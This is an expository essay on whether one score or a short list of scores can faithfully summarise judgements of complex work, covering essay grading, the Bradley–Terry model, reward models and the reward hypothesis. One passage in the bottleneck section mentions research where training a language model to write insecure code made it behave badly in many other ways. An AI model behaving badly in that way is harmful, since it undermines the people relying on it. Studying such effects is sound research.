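# Whether a few scores can faithfully summarise preferences over complex work, with essay grading as the example

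## What a score is, and three ways it can be faithful

A score is a number, or a short list of numbers, that stands for someone's judgement of a piece of work. Schools have graded essays with scores for more than a century, and AI companies now train chatbots on scores derived from people's preferences between answers. An essay or an answer can be good in one respect and poor in another, so researchers disagree about how much of a judgement a score can preserve. Some think one number is enough, some want a short list, and some doubt that any fixed set of numbers is enough.

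An invented example helps to show what is at stake. A teacher asks whether a town should close its main street to cars, and a student hands in 500 words that begin like this:

> Buses would still need a way through, but I will come to that. On Saturdays the market fills the street, no car gets in, and the shops take more money than on any other day. Ambulances are the best reason against it. The street should close to cars. Most customers walk, so the parking spaces mainly serve the shops' own staff. Bollards that drop for a bus can drop for an ambulance too.

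The argument is good because the student has evidence from the Saturday market and answers the most serious objection. The organisation is poor because the main claim doesn't appear until the fourth sentence, and two other sentences separate the objection about ambulances from its answer. Suppose the rest of the essay is similar, and the grader gives it 4 out of 6.

Someone who has not read the essay learns little from that 4, and some of what they learn is wrong. In ETS's *Analytical Writing Measure Scoring*, the guide to essay scores on the GRE (an American test for admission to graduate school), a typical 5 has "logically sound reasons and/or well-chosen examples". The student's reasons fit that description. But the guide also lists weaknesses, any one of which is enough for a 3, and limited organisation is among them. A grader torn between the two scores may well settle on 4, but a typical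 4 is "adequately focused and organized", which this essay is not. Someone who looked up the 4 in the guide would therefore think the essay was better organised, and its argument weaker, than they really are. A well-organised essay with weak reasons could also get a 4, as could an essay that was middling throughout, though the three writers need quite different advice.

### Ratings, rubrics and comparisons

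The 4 is a rating, a score that places one work on a scale with a fixed set of steps. The guide graders use is a rubric, a written list of criteria (such as organisation or use of evidence) with descriptions of the levels. GRE graders use holistic scoring, which means they give one rating for the work as a whole. In analytic scoring, a grader rates each criterion separately, then reports the ratings or combines them. The street essay might get 6 for argument, 2 for organisation and 4 for language, which average 4.

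That average treats the steps of the rating scale as equally spaced. The scale is ordinal, which means its steps have an order but no known distances between them. A 6 is better than a 4 and a 4 is better than a 2, but nothing in the rubric makes the two gaps equal.

Researchers judge scores by their reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if other graders repeated the grading. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusions people draw from it. Counting the words in each essay would produce a perfectly reliable score with very little validity as a measure of argument.

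Graders can also do without a scale and just say which of two works they prefer. A common way to turn many such pairwise comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on training AI with human feedback, sets out in detail. If work A has score a and work B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two works with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A work that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 means nothing on its own. Ordinal ratings only rank works, so the size of the gap between two ratings has no meaning.

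AI developers use the same formula to build reward models, which learn from human preferences to score an AI's answers. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. It is about 0.3 if the model gave the chosen answer a 73% probability, and 1.3 if it gave the rejected answer 73%. Developers then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

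### Order, sufficiency and recovery

People who argue over whether a score is faithful often have different tests in mind. The order test requires that whenever the grader prefers one work to another, the preferred work has the higher score. The sufficiency test requires the score to keep everything that a given decision needs. The recovery test is the most demanding, because it requires that someone who sees only the score can work out the judgement behind it, including what the grader liked and disliked.

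Reward models are meant to reproduce the order of people's preferences, with some allowance for chance. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, say explicitly that developers use these models as a target for optimisation, and that nobody should take them for an accurate picture of human values. They also list the assumptions that the practice inherited from economics and control theory. One, which some economists reject, is that people can quantify and measure all their preferences.

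Sufficiency is a concept from statistics. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the object of statistical methods as "the reduction of data", which means replacing a mass of figures too big to take in with "relatively few quantities which shall adequately represent the whole". He called a summary sufficient when no other summary of the same data adds any information about the quantity being estimated. For example, if a coin that may be biased is tossed a hundred times independently, the number of heads keeps all the information in the tosses about the bias, but not the order in which heads and tails came up. Testing whether each toss affects the next requires that order, so the count is not sufficient for that question.

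Two of Fisher's examples carry over to grading. Statisticians commonly estimate how widely measurements spread around their average from either the absolute size of the deviations or their squares. Each method gives a single number, and each gives the right answer when applied to the whole population. For data that follow the bell curve, though, an investigator who uses the absolute deviations needs about 14% more observations to estimate the spread equally well. So two scores of the same length can keep different amounts of information, and it makes sense to ask whether a particular number is a good one before asking whether one number is enough. Fisher's other example concerns tables that compare recovery from smallpox among vaccinated and unvaccinated patients. One school of statisticians treated the proportion of patients who were vaccinated as relevant information, and others dismissed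 it. The mathematics of sufficiency applies only after someone has decided what is relevant, and people often disagree about that when grading essays.

Kempthorne (2016) explains in *Sufficiency*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, that a decision rule can go wrong by ignoring information that matters, or be needlessly complex because it uses information that does not. A decision-maker who has a sufficient summary can ignore the rest of the data. The street essay's 4 is sufficient for admission to a writing course if an admissions officer who knew the grader's whole judgement would do no better than one who saw only the 4. The test is whether the college would have picked the same students had it known more, so a policy of admitting everybody with a 4 or more does not show that the score is sufficient. The 4 is clearly not sufficient for a teacher deciding what the student should practise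 next, because a disorganised writer and a writer with thin arguments need different lessons.

A score can be sufficient for a decision without preserving order, and the reverse is also possible. A pass or fail may be all an admissions office needs, even though it ties hundreds of essays that a grader could have ranked. A perfect ranking by overall quality may be little use to a debating club that cares only about argument. Recovery would guarantee both order and sufficiency, since anyone who could reconstruct the full judgement could use it to rank the works and make the decision.

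### How much a rating can hold

Information theory gives a quick test of recovery. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three bits, because three such questions distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 cases. Picking out one of six takes log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. A rating on a six-point scale can therefore carry at most 2.58 bits, and only if graders use all six steps equally often; real ratings carry less. ETS reports GRE essay scores in half points from 0 to 6, which gives thirteen possible scores and a maximum of 3.7 bits.

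The essay holds far more information than the rating. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured the information in English by having people guess a text letter by letter. The easier a letter is to guess, the less information it carries. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the guesser got 89 right at the first attempt. From such experiments, Shannon estimated in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter when the reader already has up to 100 earlier letters. At Shannon's average of 4.5 letters per word, a 500-word essay has 2,250 letters and holds about 2,250 bits, roughly 870 times as much as the rating can carry.

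Researchers have now repeated the same guessing game with language models on a much larger scale, and the estimate has held up fairly well. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports the equivalent of 3.7 bits per token for a large model run on 925 stories from Reddit. A token is the unit of text that such models read, typically three or four characters long, so this is again about one bit per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) also reports a figure within Shannon's range when the models had 100 characters of context. But the figure kept falling as the context grew to around 10,000 characters, and for ordinary web text it showed no sign of levelling off. One bit per character may therefore be too high for long texts, but this hardly matters here, because the essay has about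 2,750 characters including spaces and would still hold nearly 1,400 bits at half a bit each.

Recovery requires reconstructing only the grader's judgement from the score, not the essay itself. The judgement contains much less information than the essay, but still too much for one score to preserve. Suppose it consisted of three ratings from 1 to 6, for argument, organisation and language. There are 216 such profiles, and if all were equally likely, identifying the grader's would take 7.75 bits. Twenty-five of them average exactly 4, and 73 have averages that round to 4. A reader who sees only the 4 cannot tell whether the ratings were 6, 2 and 4 or 2, 6 and 4.

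Mutual information measures how much information does get through. It is the average number of bits you learn about one quantity from knowing another. In this example, the mutual information between the rounded average and the profile is about 2.1 bits out of 7.75. It falls short of the 2.58 ceiling because middling averages are much more common than extreme ones. If good argument and good organisation tend to go together, the profile contains less information to begin with and the loss is smaller. But a real judgement contains more than three ratings, such as which sentences in the street essay were out of place.

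Later processing cannot restore what the score dropped, because anything computed from the score alone carries no more information about the original judgement than the score does. This result is called the data-processing inequality. A chatbot that receives only the 4 can write a fluent paragraph of feedback about organisation, but it cannot determine from the 4 that organisation was the problem. That information has to come from another source, such as the essay or the grader's notes. Averaging several graders' ratings can add information without violating the inequality, because each grader has read the essay.

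The same inequality shows why a large loss of bits can be harmless. Xie, in a university lecture on information theory, applies it to statistical summaries, which can hold at most as much information about the quantity of interest as the full data do. According to lecture notes from MIT, the two amounts are equal exactly when the summary is sufficient in Fisher's sense. For example, a record of a hundred tosses of a fair coin holds 100 bits. The number of heads has only 101 possible values, so it carries less than 6.7 bits, yet it loses no information about the coin's bias. A six-point rating fails at recovery as soon as the judgement has more than a few parts, but counting the bits in an essay cannot show that the rating is insufficient for a particular decision.

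Recording which of two essays is better also takes little information, at most one bit. But six steps are too few to rank a whole class of 30. Even if the grader spreads the ratings evenly, with five essays at each step, 60 of the 435 pairs would tie. A finer scale would remove the ties if graders could use the extra steps consistently. The serious disagreement is over whether the essays have a single order for the score to reproduce, and over which decisions a score is good enough for.

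### One number from an intricate judgement

Arguments about scores often confuse the number of dimensions in a score, meaning how many numbers it contains, with the complexity of the rule that produces them. Counting an essay's paragraphs, commas and spelling mistakes gives three numbers by a trivial rule. A reward model gives only one number, but billions of adjustable values may go into it. Lambert explains that developers usually take an entire language model and attach a small final layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into that number. In *The Nature of Preferences*, another chapter of the same book, Lambert writes that modelling preferences at best "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". A scalar is a single number, so this compression loses information in the output but doesn't limit how subtle the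 rule can be.

Human graders work by intricate rules too. A grader might forgive poor organisation in an essay with an exceptional argument, refuse to forgive it in a set of safety instructions, and mark down an otherwise excellent piece heavily for one invented fact. No fixed set of weights on the criteria would reproduce this behaviour, but the grader can still give each work a single number, and those numbers can rank the works in the order the grader prefers. So the common complaint that quality is not a weighted sum of criteria is an objection only to computing the score with a simple formula. An intricate rule does not help with recovery, though, because a six-point rating carries at most 2.58 bits however much thought went into it.

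Under any rule, giving each essay a single number puts the essays in one order. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, so no single number can reproduce the preferences of a grader who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two leads of 1 add up to a lead of 2, and A must beat C 88% of the time. If graders actually split evenly between A and C, no scores in the model fit all three results. Everyone who uses the score also gets the same order. A grader who cares most about argument will put the street essay above the neat essay with thin reasons, and a grader who cares most about organisation will put it below, so a single number can agree with only one of them.

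## The view that one number is enough

If a grader can compare every pair of essays in a pile, one number per essay can reproduce all the comparisons exactly, unless some of them run in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A). This holds however many qualities the grader cares about, so it is a starting point for people who think one number is enough.

### From comparisons to a score

The result requires the grader's preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two essays, the grader either prefers one or considers them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. Each essay's score can then be the number of other essays it beats. If a grader puts A first, B and C level, and D last, the scores for A, B, C and D are 3, 1, 1 and 0.

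Scoring each essay by the number of essays it beats works for any finite pile. If A beats B, then by transitivity A also beats everything B beats, so A's count is at least one higher because it also includes B. If A and B are level, they beat exactly the same essays and get the same count. Both conditions are also necessary. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so no single number can match the preferences of a grader who can't compare some pair of essays or whose preferences aren't transitive.

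Counting fails for infinite sets, because two works may both beat infinitely many others. All possible texts can still go in one numbered list, for instance by length and then alphabetically. If the first text on the list has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, each text can be scored by the total weight of the texts it beats, and the same proof applies.

A single score can fail to represent preferences when qualities vary continuously. Suppose a grader ranks essays by argument and uses organisation only to break ties, with both qualities measured to unlimited precision. Each level of argument would need its own range of scores, to leave room for differences in organisation, and no two ranges could overlap. The number line does not have room for that many separate ranges. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a score does exist if preferences are also continuous,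 which means roughly that a small enough change to a work never reverses a clear preference. The problem hardly matters for essay grading, because with six-point ratings, ten times the rating for argument plus the rating for organisation puts the essays in the order this grader wants.

### What gambles add

Choosing between uncertain outcomes takes more than a ranking of them. Suppose a magazine editor can commission a dependable writer, who will deliver a decent essay, or an erratic one, whose essay will be either superb or terrible. Ranking the three possible essays is not enough to determine which writer the editor should prefer. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when someone's choices between gambles can be represented by giving each outcome a score, so that the gamble they prefer has the higher average score.

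*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the four conditions. Preferences between gambles must be complete and transitive. They must also satisfy independence, which means that an editor who prefers essay A to essay B must prefer a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin. The last condition is continuity, which means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as getting B for certain.

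Continuity provides a way to measure the score. The superb essay scores 1 and the terrible one 0. If the editor is indifferent between a guaranteed decent essay and a gamble with a 70% chance of the superb one and a 30% chance of the terrible one, the decent essay scores 0.7. The editor should hire the erratic writer only if the chance of a superb essay is above 70%.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between scores were not. A beats B by as much as C beats D if the editor is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. The distances between these scores are therefore meaningful, unlike those between ordinal ratings, although a single score still means nothing on its own. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that such numbers have meaning only through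 the preferences they represent, so two sets of numbers that represent the same preferences mean the same thing.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores instead describes how predictably people choose one work over the other. An essay with one typo corrected might win nearly every comparison with the uncorrected version, although nobody would risk much to get the correction. Developers fit reward models with Bradley–Terry, but according to *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture by Lambert that accompanies the textbook, they rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to justify using a single reward.

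### When the total is sufficient

These theorems are about preserving preferences. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch gave the one-number view a result about sufficiency, in a model of test answers that he published in 1960. The model gives each student an ability a and each question a difficulty d:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a student competing against a question. If the model holds, the number of right answers is a sufficient statistic for the student's ability, which means that knowing which questions the student got right adds nothing to the estimate.

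Two questions are enough to show why. Let their difficulties be d₁ and d₂, and suppose that, for a student of given ability, success on one doesn't affect the chance of success on the other. Then

P(only the first right) = e^(a − d₁) / K

P(only the second right) = e^(a − d₂) / K

where K = (1 + e^(a − d₁))(1 + e^(a − d₂)) in both cases. For a student with exactly one right answer, the chance that it was the first question is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. K and the ability both cancel, leaving

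1 / (1 + e^(d₁ − d₂))

If the two questions have difficulties 0 and 1, a student of ability 0 has a 36.6% chance of getting only the easy one right and a 13.4% chance of getting only the hard one right. For a student of ability 2, the chances are 23.7% and 8.7%. At either ability, if the student gets exactly one question right, there is a 73% chance that it is the easy one. So a student who gets only the hard question right has shown no more ability than one who gets only the easy question right.

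The same reasoning could apply to an essay if its criteria worked like questions on a test. The scores for argument and organisation would both have to depend on a single writing ability, and the street essay's mixture of strong argument and poor organisation would have to be due to chance. Each criterion would also have to be equally sensitive to that ability. If one criterion separates strong writers from weak ones more sharply than another, ability no longer cancels and the plain total isn't sufficient, but a weighted total is, so one number is still enough. If argument and organisation are separate skills, no single total can be sufficient for both. Even where Rasch's model holds, the total is sufficient only for estimating ability, not for deciding what to teach next.

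Some early evidence suggested that tests of writing measure a single ability. Huddleston (1952), in *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, compared essay questions, objective questions and exercises in revising paragraphs, and could not show that any of them measured anything beyond general verbal ability. An ordinary verbal test measured writing ability better than any of the three, and Huddleston wrote that attempts to improve essay tests had hit "a stone wall".

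### Decisions that force an order

A college with 500 applicants and 200 places must admit some and reject the rest, however subtle its readers' opinions are. Someone has to decide how far an essay's strong arguments make up for its poor organisation. Supporters of holistic scoring want the grader to decide this while reading the essay, instead of leaving it to a formula that combines separate ratings later.

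Stephen Wiseman, an English examiner, argued in 1949 for giving each essay a single overall mark. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) describes the system he was defending, which began in Devon in 1940 as part of the selection of children for grammar schools. About 2,500 pupils who had come in the middle third on a short-answer test wrote an essay. Four teachers read each essay quickly and rated it independently on a 13-point scale, and the examiners averaged the ratings. Wiseman had often marked essays criterion by criterion and found that the obviously best one did not come top. He thought a total impression gave sounder judgements of anything so complex, though he agreed that separate criteria were better for teaching. A decade earlier, however, B. M. D. Cast had compared the methods of 12 teachers marking 40 compositions, and found that detailed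 analysis distinguished between the pupils slightly better than general impressions did.

In the United States the main obstacle was reliability. The College Board, which runs college entrance tests, had dropped essays in 1941. Huot stresses in *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study* that measurement specialists devised holistic scoring to get independent readers to agree. When the Board's composition test again included a 20-minute essay in December 1963, about 80,000 candidates took it and 145 readers marked the essays within a week. Coffman, McConville and Myers assessed the reliability of the marking on a sample of 125 papers in *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964).

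Averaging several readings makes a score more reliable, because individual readers' quirks partly cancel. If one reading has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the average of n readings has reliability

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For example, if one reading had a reliability of 0.4, two would have 0.57 and five would have 0.77.

*The Measurement of Writing Ability* (1966), by Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman, made holistic scoring respectable. The researchers wanted to know whether the College Board's composition test, including its multiple-choice questions, measured writing, so they needed a trustworthy measure of writing to compare it with. Osmond Palmer, who chaired the Board's test committee, insisted that each student write five essays and that five readers judge each one as a whole. Readers used a three-level scale, but each student received 25 ratings,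 so totals can run from 25 to 75 if the levels count as 1, 2 and 3. According to Haswell and Elliot, the researchers found that rapid holistic scoring was reliable and that an essay added information that the other exercises did not provide.

The study is good evidence that a number from quick overall judgements can be stable and useful. It is weaker evidence that the number captures everything important about writing, because the study used the holistic total as its standard. Anything the readers ignored, or that was lost when they chose among three levels, was also missing from that standard.

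Colleges later used such totals to place students. *Multiple Views of L1 Writing Score Reliability* (Brown, 2007) analysed the results of 6,875 students at the University of Hawai‘i. Each student wrote two essays, and two readers gave each essay a single rating from 0 to 5. The rubric listed six aspects of the writing for readers to consider, from evidence to punctuation, but only the total of the four ratings decided which of four courses the student took. Students with 15 or more went into an accelerated course, and those with 6 or less into a remedial one.

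The reliability of one rating was about 0.5, and that of the total of four ratings was between 0.70 and 0.82, depending on the method of calculation. The highest figures come from extending the agreement between two readers of the same essay to four ratings, so they ignore how a student's writing varies by topic. With a reliability of 0.74, the typical error in a total was about 1.3 points, while the band for one course was only three points wide. The total sorted most students sensibly, but the course given to a student near a boundary could depend on who read the essays.

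### Goals as a single reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a system called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward at each step is one number. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of such a reward.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a different claim, although Sutton is a co-author and people often confuse the two claims. It suggests that abilities such as perception and language would arise in an agent that maximised a single reward in a rich enough environment. Its example is AlphaZero, which received a reward only at the end of a game of Go: +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it learned openings, local tactics and how to balance influence against territory. So a learner can pick up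 many distinct skills from a number that describes none of them. But the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas an essay's reward has to come from someone's judgement.

Silver and colleagues also think one number can express a wide range of goals. It can combine several objectives with weights, reflect a taste for risk, or come from a person who cannot define what they want but recognises it when they see it. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply that agents need several rewards.

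Bowling and colleagues proved exactly which preferences fit the reward hypothesis when the reward at each step depends only on that step. The preferences must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth. The fifth is that putting the same step in front of two possible continuations may shrink the gap between them by a factor that depends only on the step, but must never reverse their order.

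A reasonable goal can break the fifth condition. For example, an editor might accept British or American spelling, but not a mixture. After "colour", the editor prefers "centre" to "center", and after "color" the preference reverses. A reward that depends only on the current word can't favour "centre" in one case and "center" in the other, so no sum of such rewards can express the rule. A single score for the finished text can express it, because the score can depend on both words. Reward models that score whole answers avoid the problem in the same way.

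Independence is harder to satisfy when a goal includes a limit. Suppose a company wants the most helpful chatbot, provided that no more than 1% of answers contain an invented fact. Model A scores 5 for helpfulness and invents facts in 1% of its answers. Model B scores 8 but has a rate of 2%, so the company prefers A. Model C scores 4 and never invents anything. If the company sends half its users to C, sending the rest to B gives an average helpfulness of 6 and a rate of exactly 1%, while sending them to A gives an average helpfulness of only 4.5. The company now prefers B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with limits on averages can fall outside the reward hypothesis. A defender of the single number would tell the company to replace the limit with a fixed trade-off, by deciding how much helpfulness it would give up to avoid one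 invented fact, but the company may reasonably still want a limit.

### The bottleneck argument

Even if values can be represented by one number, a machine still has to learn them. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online forum post, argues that it can do so only because human values are simpler than they look. The post proposes that evolution squeezed human motivation through a few narrow channels in the brain. On this view, the inconsistency of people's values is a sign of this compression, which also makes the values easier to learn.

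The post relies on a formula from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning a goal by watching an expert pursue it. The number of demonstrations is

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features that the goal depends on, ε is the acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ reflects how far ahead the expert looks. With ε at 0.1, δ at 0.05 and a horizon of about 100 steps (γ = 0.99), a goal with 1,000 features takes about 21 billion demonstrations. One with ten features takes about 120 million, which is nearly 180 times fewer (the post rounds this to 200).

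The calculation is not enough to support the post's conclusion. Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but it does not show that a learner with fewer must fail. The low-dimensional case also has ten features, so the argument supports using a short list of scores at least as well as it supports using a single number.

One commenter also supported this view with experiments in which training a language model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, made it behave badly in many other ways. Often one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control this change, which suggested to the commenter that a model's morality has very few dimensions. Another commenter replied that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The direction works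 only because the rest of the model already contains a concept of elephants, and the same is true of goodness. The first commenter largely accepted this, but still expected fewer than ten directions to account for most of the variation in how people judge actions.

The elephant reply is right about what a single direction can show. Such a direction, like a reward model's score, may be the simple output of a very complicated rule. So finding one direction for goodness is evidence that a model's overall assessment can be summarised, but not that goodness is simple to describe or learn.

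### What the case assumes

The case for one number rests on four premises: completeness, transitivity, a single judge or an agreed panel, and a fixed purpose.

A grader's preferences are complete if the grader can compare any two essays, even if only to judge them equally good. They are incomplete if the grader cannot say how a moving memoir compares with a rigorous proof. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out incomparable goals. Forcing a grader to choose will fill the gap in the data, but the choice may not reflect any preference the grader had.

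Transitivity can fail too, and Lambert warns that it may when the choices are complex. He also doubts that people's preferences meet the other conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because preferences drift over time and depend on how a question is framed. He further objects that preferences are multidimensional, but multidimensional preferences can still meet all the conditions.

The premise about judges matters because consistent graders can form an inconsistent panel. Suppose one grader ranks three essays A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Averaging ratings always produces an order, but that order may match no grader's own. In practice, graders agree a good deal. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), an ETS study of 20 readers and 38 essays, found a large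 general factor, meaning that much of the variation in the marks followed one common ranking. It also found three weaker groupings, which may have reflected schools of thought about good writing or just chance.

One number is enough only if the purpose of the grading is fixed, even for a single, perfectly consistent grader. The same grader may rank the street essay first when choosing a debating team and last when choosing someone to write safety instructions. Neither ranking is a mistake, so each essay needs a separate score for each purpose.

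## The view that a short list of numbers is enough

People who favour a short list of scores think that quality has several parts, that graders can name them, and that a score for each part keeps information that a total hides. If a grader rates the street essay 6 for argument, 2 for organisation and 4 for language, the debating club can give most weight to argument, and the employer who needs someone to write safety instructions can give most weight to organisation, without either of them reading the essay again. They could not do this with only the average of 4. People who hold this view accept that someone often has to combine the scores to make a decision, but they want to keep the list as well.

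### From marking schemes to profiles

Examiners used weighted lists of criteria long before anyone had studied which criteria belonged on them. Around 1934, Philip Hartog and Edmond Rhodes asked ten experienced British teachers to mark 75 essays by general impression. They also had the teachers mark another 75 essays of similar quality for ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting. Haswell and Elliot report that the impression marks were more spread out and the criterion marks were higher. The psychologist Cyril Burt, who analysed the results, thought that even a general impression came from distinguishable elements, which readers might value very differently.

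Paul Diederich, a researcher at ETS, tried to discover the criteria from readers' behaviour. In 1961 he, John French and Sydell Carlton analysed the marks of 53 readers to find groups with similar tastes, and used the readers' comments to work out what each group cared about. They named five factors: ideas, form, flavour (roughly, the personality that comes through in the writing), mechanics and wording. The list therefore began as a description of how readers differ from one another, which doesn't show that a single reader can judge the five separately. The factors were also correlated, which Haswell and Elliot take as support for a single overall score.

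In 1966, Diederich offered teachers a scale with eight criteria, each rated from 1 to 5. In its best-known form, ideas and organisation count double, while wording, flavour, usage, punctuation, spelling and handwriting count once, so totals run from 10 to 50. Suppose the street essay gets 5 for ideas, 2 for organisation and 3 for everything else. Its total is 10 + 4 + 18 = 32. An essay with 2 for ideas, 5 for organisation and 3 for everything else also totals 32.

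Diederich seems to have cared more about the separate ratings than the total. Haswell (2014), in *Review Essay*, argues that he intended the scale as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers settle their disagreements, and that using it to give papers a single score went against his aims. Diederich had earlier drafted a long student record, with 97 items in six categories. Naming the criteria did not make graders agree, either. In 1960 C. C. Anderson tested an earlier Diederich scale, which gave half the marks for quality of thought, on eight essays by each of 55 students. The three markers gave discrepant marks to 78% of the students.

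Haswell traces the profile rubrics that teachers of English as a second language adopted in the 1980s directly to Diederich's scale. The best known, by Holly Jacobs and colleagues (1981), allows 30 points for content, 25 for language use, 20 each for organisation and vocabulary, and 5 for mechanics. Punctuation, spelling and handwriting make up 30% of the maximum on Diederich's scale but only 5% on the Jacobs scale. Two lists with similar criteria can therefore rank the same essays quite differently. In primary-trait scoring, which appeared in the 1970s, the criterion instead depends on the task, so graders judge a persuasive letter mainly on how well it persuades.

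### When the parts can be added

The standard account of how to combine several measures into one number is multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The simplest combination is additive:

V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the rating on the first criterion, and v₁ converts that rating into value. A weighted sum is the special case in which each conversion multiplies the rating by a fixed weight, so every step on a criterion is worth the same. The general additive form allows, for example, the step from 1 to 2 for organisation to be worth more than the step from 5 to 6.

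Adding the ratings is justified when the criteria are preferentially independent, meaning that if two essays have the same ratings on some criteria, those shared ratings don't affect which essay the grader prefers. Suppose two essays both get 2 for language, and the grader prefers the one with 6 for argument and 3 for organisation to the one with 4 for argument and 5 for organisation. The grader must still prefer it if both get 5 for language. If at least three criteria matter, an additive score exists when this independence holds for every group of criteria and the grader's preferences are continuous. If only two matter, the way the grader trades one against the other must also meet an extra condition.

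A fabricated source can break this independence. Suppose a teacher prefers elegant prose to clumsy prose when the sources are real, but considers all essays with invented sources equally worthless. Style then matters only when the sources are real, so no additive score can reproduce the teacher's preferences. A large penalty comes close. If argument and style are each rated from 1 to 6 and added together, deducting 11 points for an invented source puts every essay that has one below every essay that doesn't. That would satisfy a teacher who only wanted to stop good style from making up for a fabrication. But it would still rank an elegant fabrication above a clumsy one, so the first teacher needs a veto that sets the whole score to zero, which still gives each essay a single number.

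Gambles require a stronger condition. An additive score treats an even chance of an essay that is superb or terrible in both argument and style as equal to an even chance of one that is superb in argument alone or in style alone. An editor who can't publish an essay with either fault would prefer the first gamble, because it at least offers a chance of something publishable. If the editor's preferences between gambles on one criterion don't depend on the level of the other, Keeney and Raiffa's theory gives

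U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

where u₁ and u₂ run from 0 to 1. With k₁ and k₂ both at 0.2, an essay that is superb in only one respect scores 0.2, and one that is superb in both scores 1. The first gamble is then worth 0.5 on average and the second only 0.2.

### Three essays and a weighted sum

Now suppose a teacher rates three essays from 0 to 10 for argument and style, and thinks the balanced one is best.

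| Essay | Argument | Style | Average | Lower rating | Sum of square roots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3.16 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 3.16 |

Suppose essay A is rated 10 for argument and 0 for style, essay B is rated 4 for both, and essay C is rated 0 for argument and 10 for style. No weighted sum with non-negative weights puts B first. If argument has weight w and style has weight 1 − w, then A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w), and B scores 4. The scores of A and C add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Scoring each essay by its lower rating does put B first, because B scores 4 and the other two score 0.

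The sum of square roots is an additive score, and it also puts B first. So adding up the criteria can match the teacher's preference, provided that the first few points on each criterion count for more than the last few. The weighted sum fails because it treats every point on a criterion equally. The average of A's and C's ratings is 5 for both argument and style, and a weighted sum will always rank A or C above an essay rated below 5 on both. If B had 6 for each, it would come first with equal weights.

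The example is therefore a good objection to weighted sums but not to single numbers, since the lower rating is also one number per essay.

### The dispute over a single reward

The same distinction matters in the dispute over reward in AI. Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues replied that sometimes no linear weighting will select a good compromise, as with essay B. They are right about weighted sums. They also say that no single number can represent a preference that uses one objective only to break ties in another, but a single number can do this when essays are rated on six-point scales.

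In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that a non-linear function can turn several objectives into one reward, but argue that doing so has drawbacks. Their example is an agent that must maximise one objective while reaching a threshold on another. Its total for the second objective may cross the threshold and later fall back, so the reward is unknown until the task ends. The agent gets no feedback along the way and learns slowly. This objection is weaker for chatbots, because reward models usually score only the finished answer.

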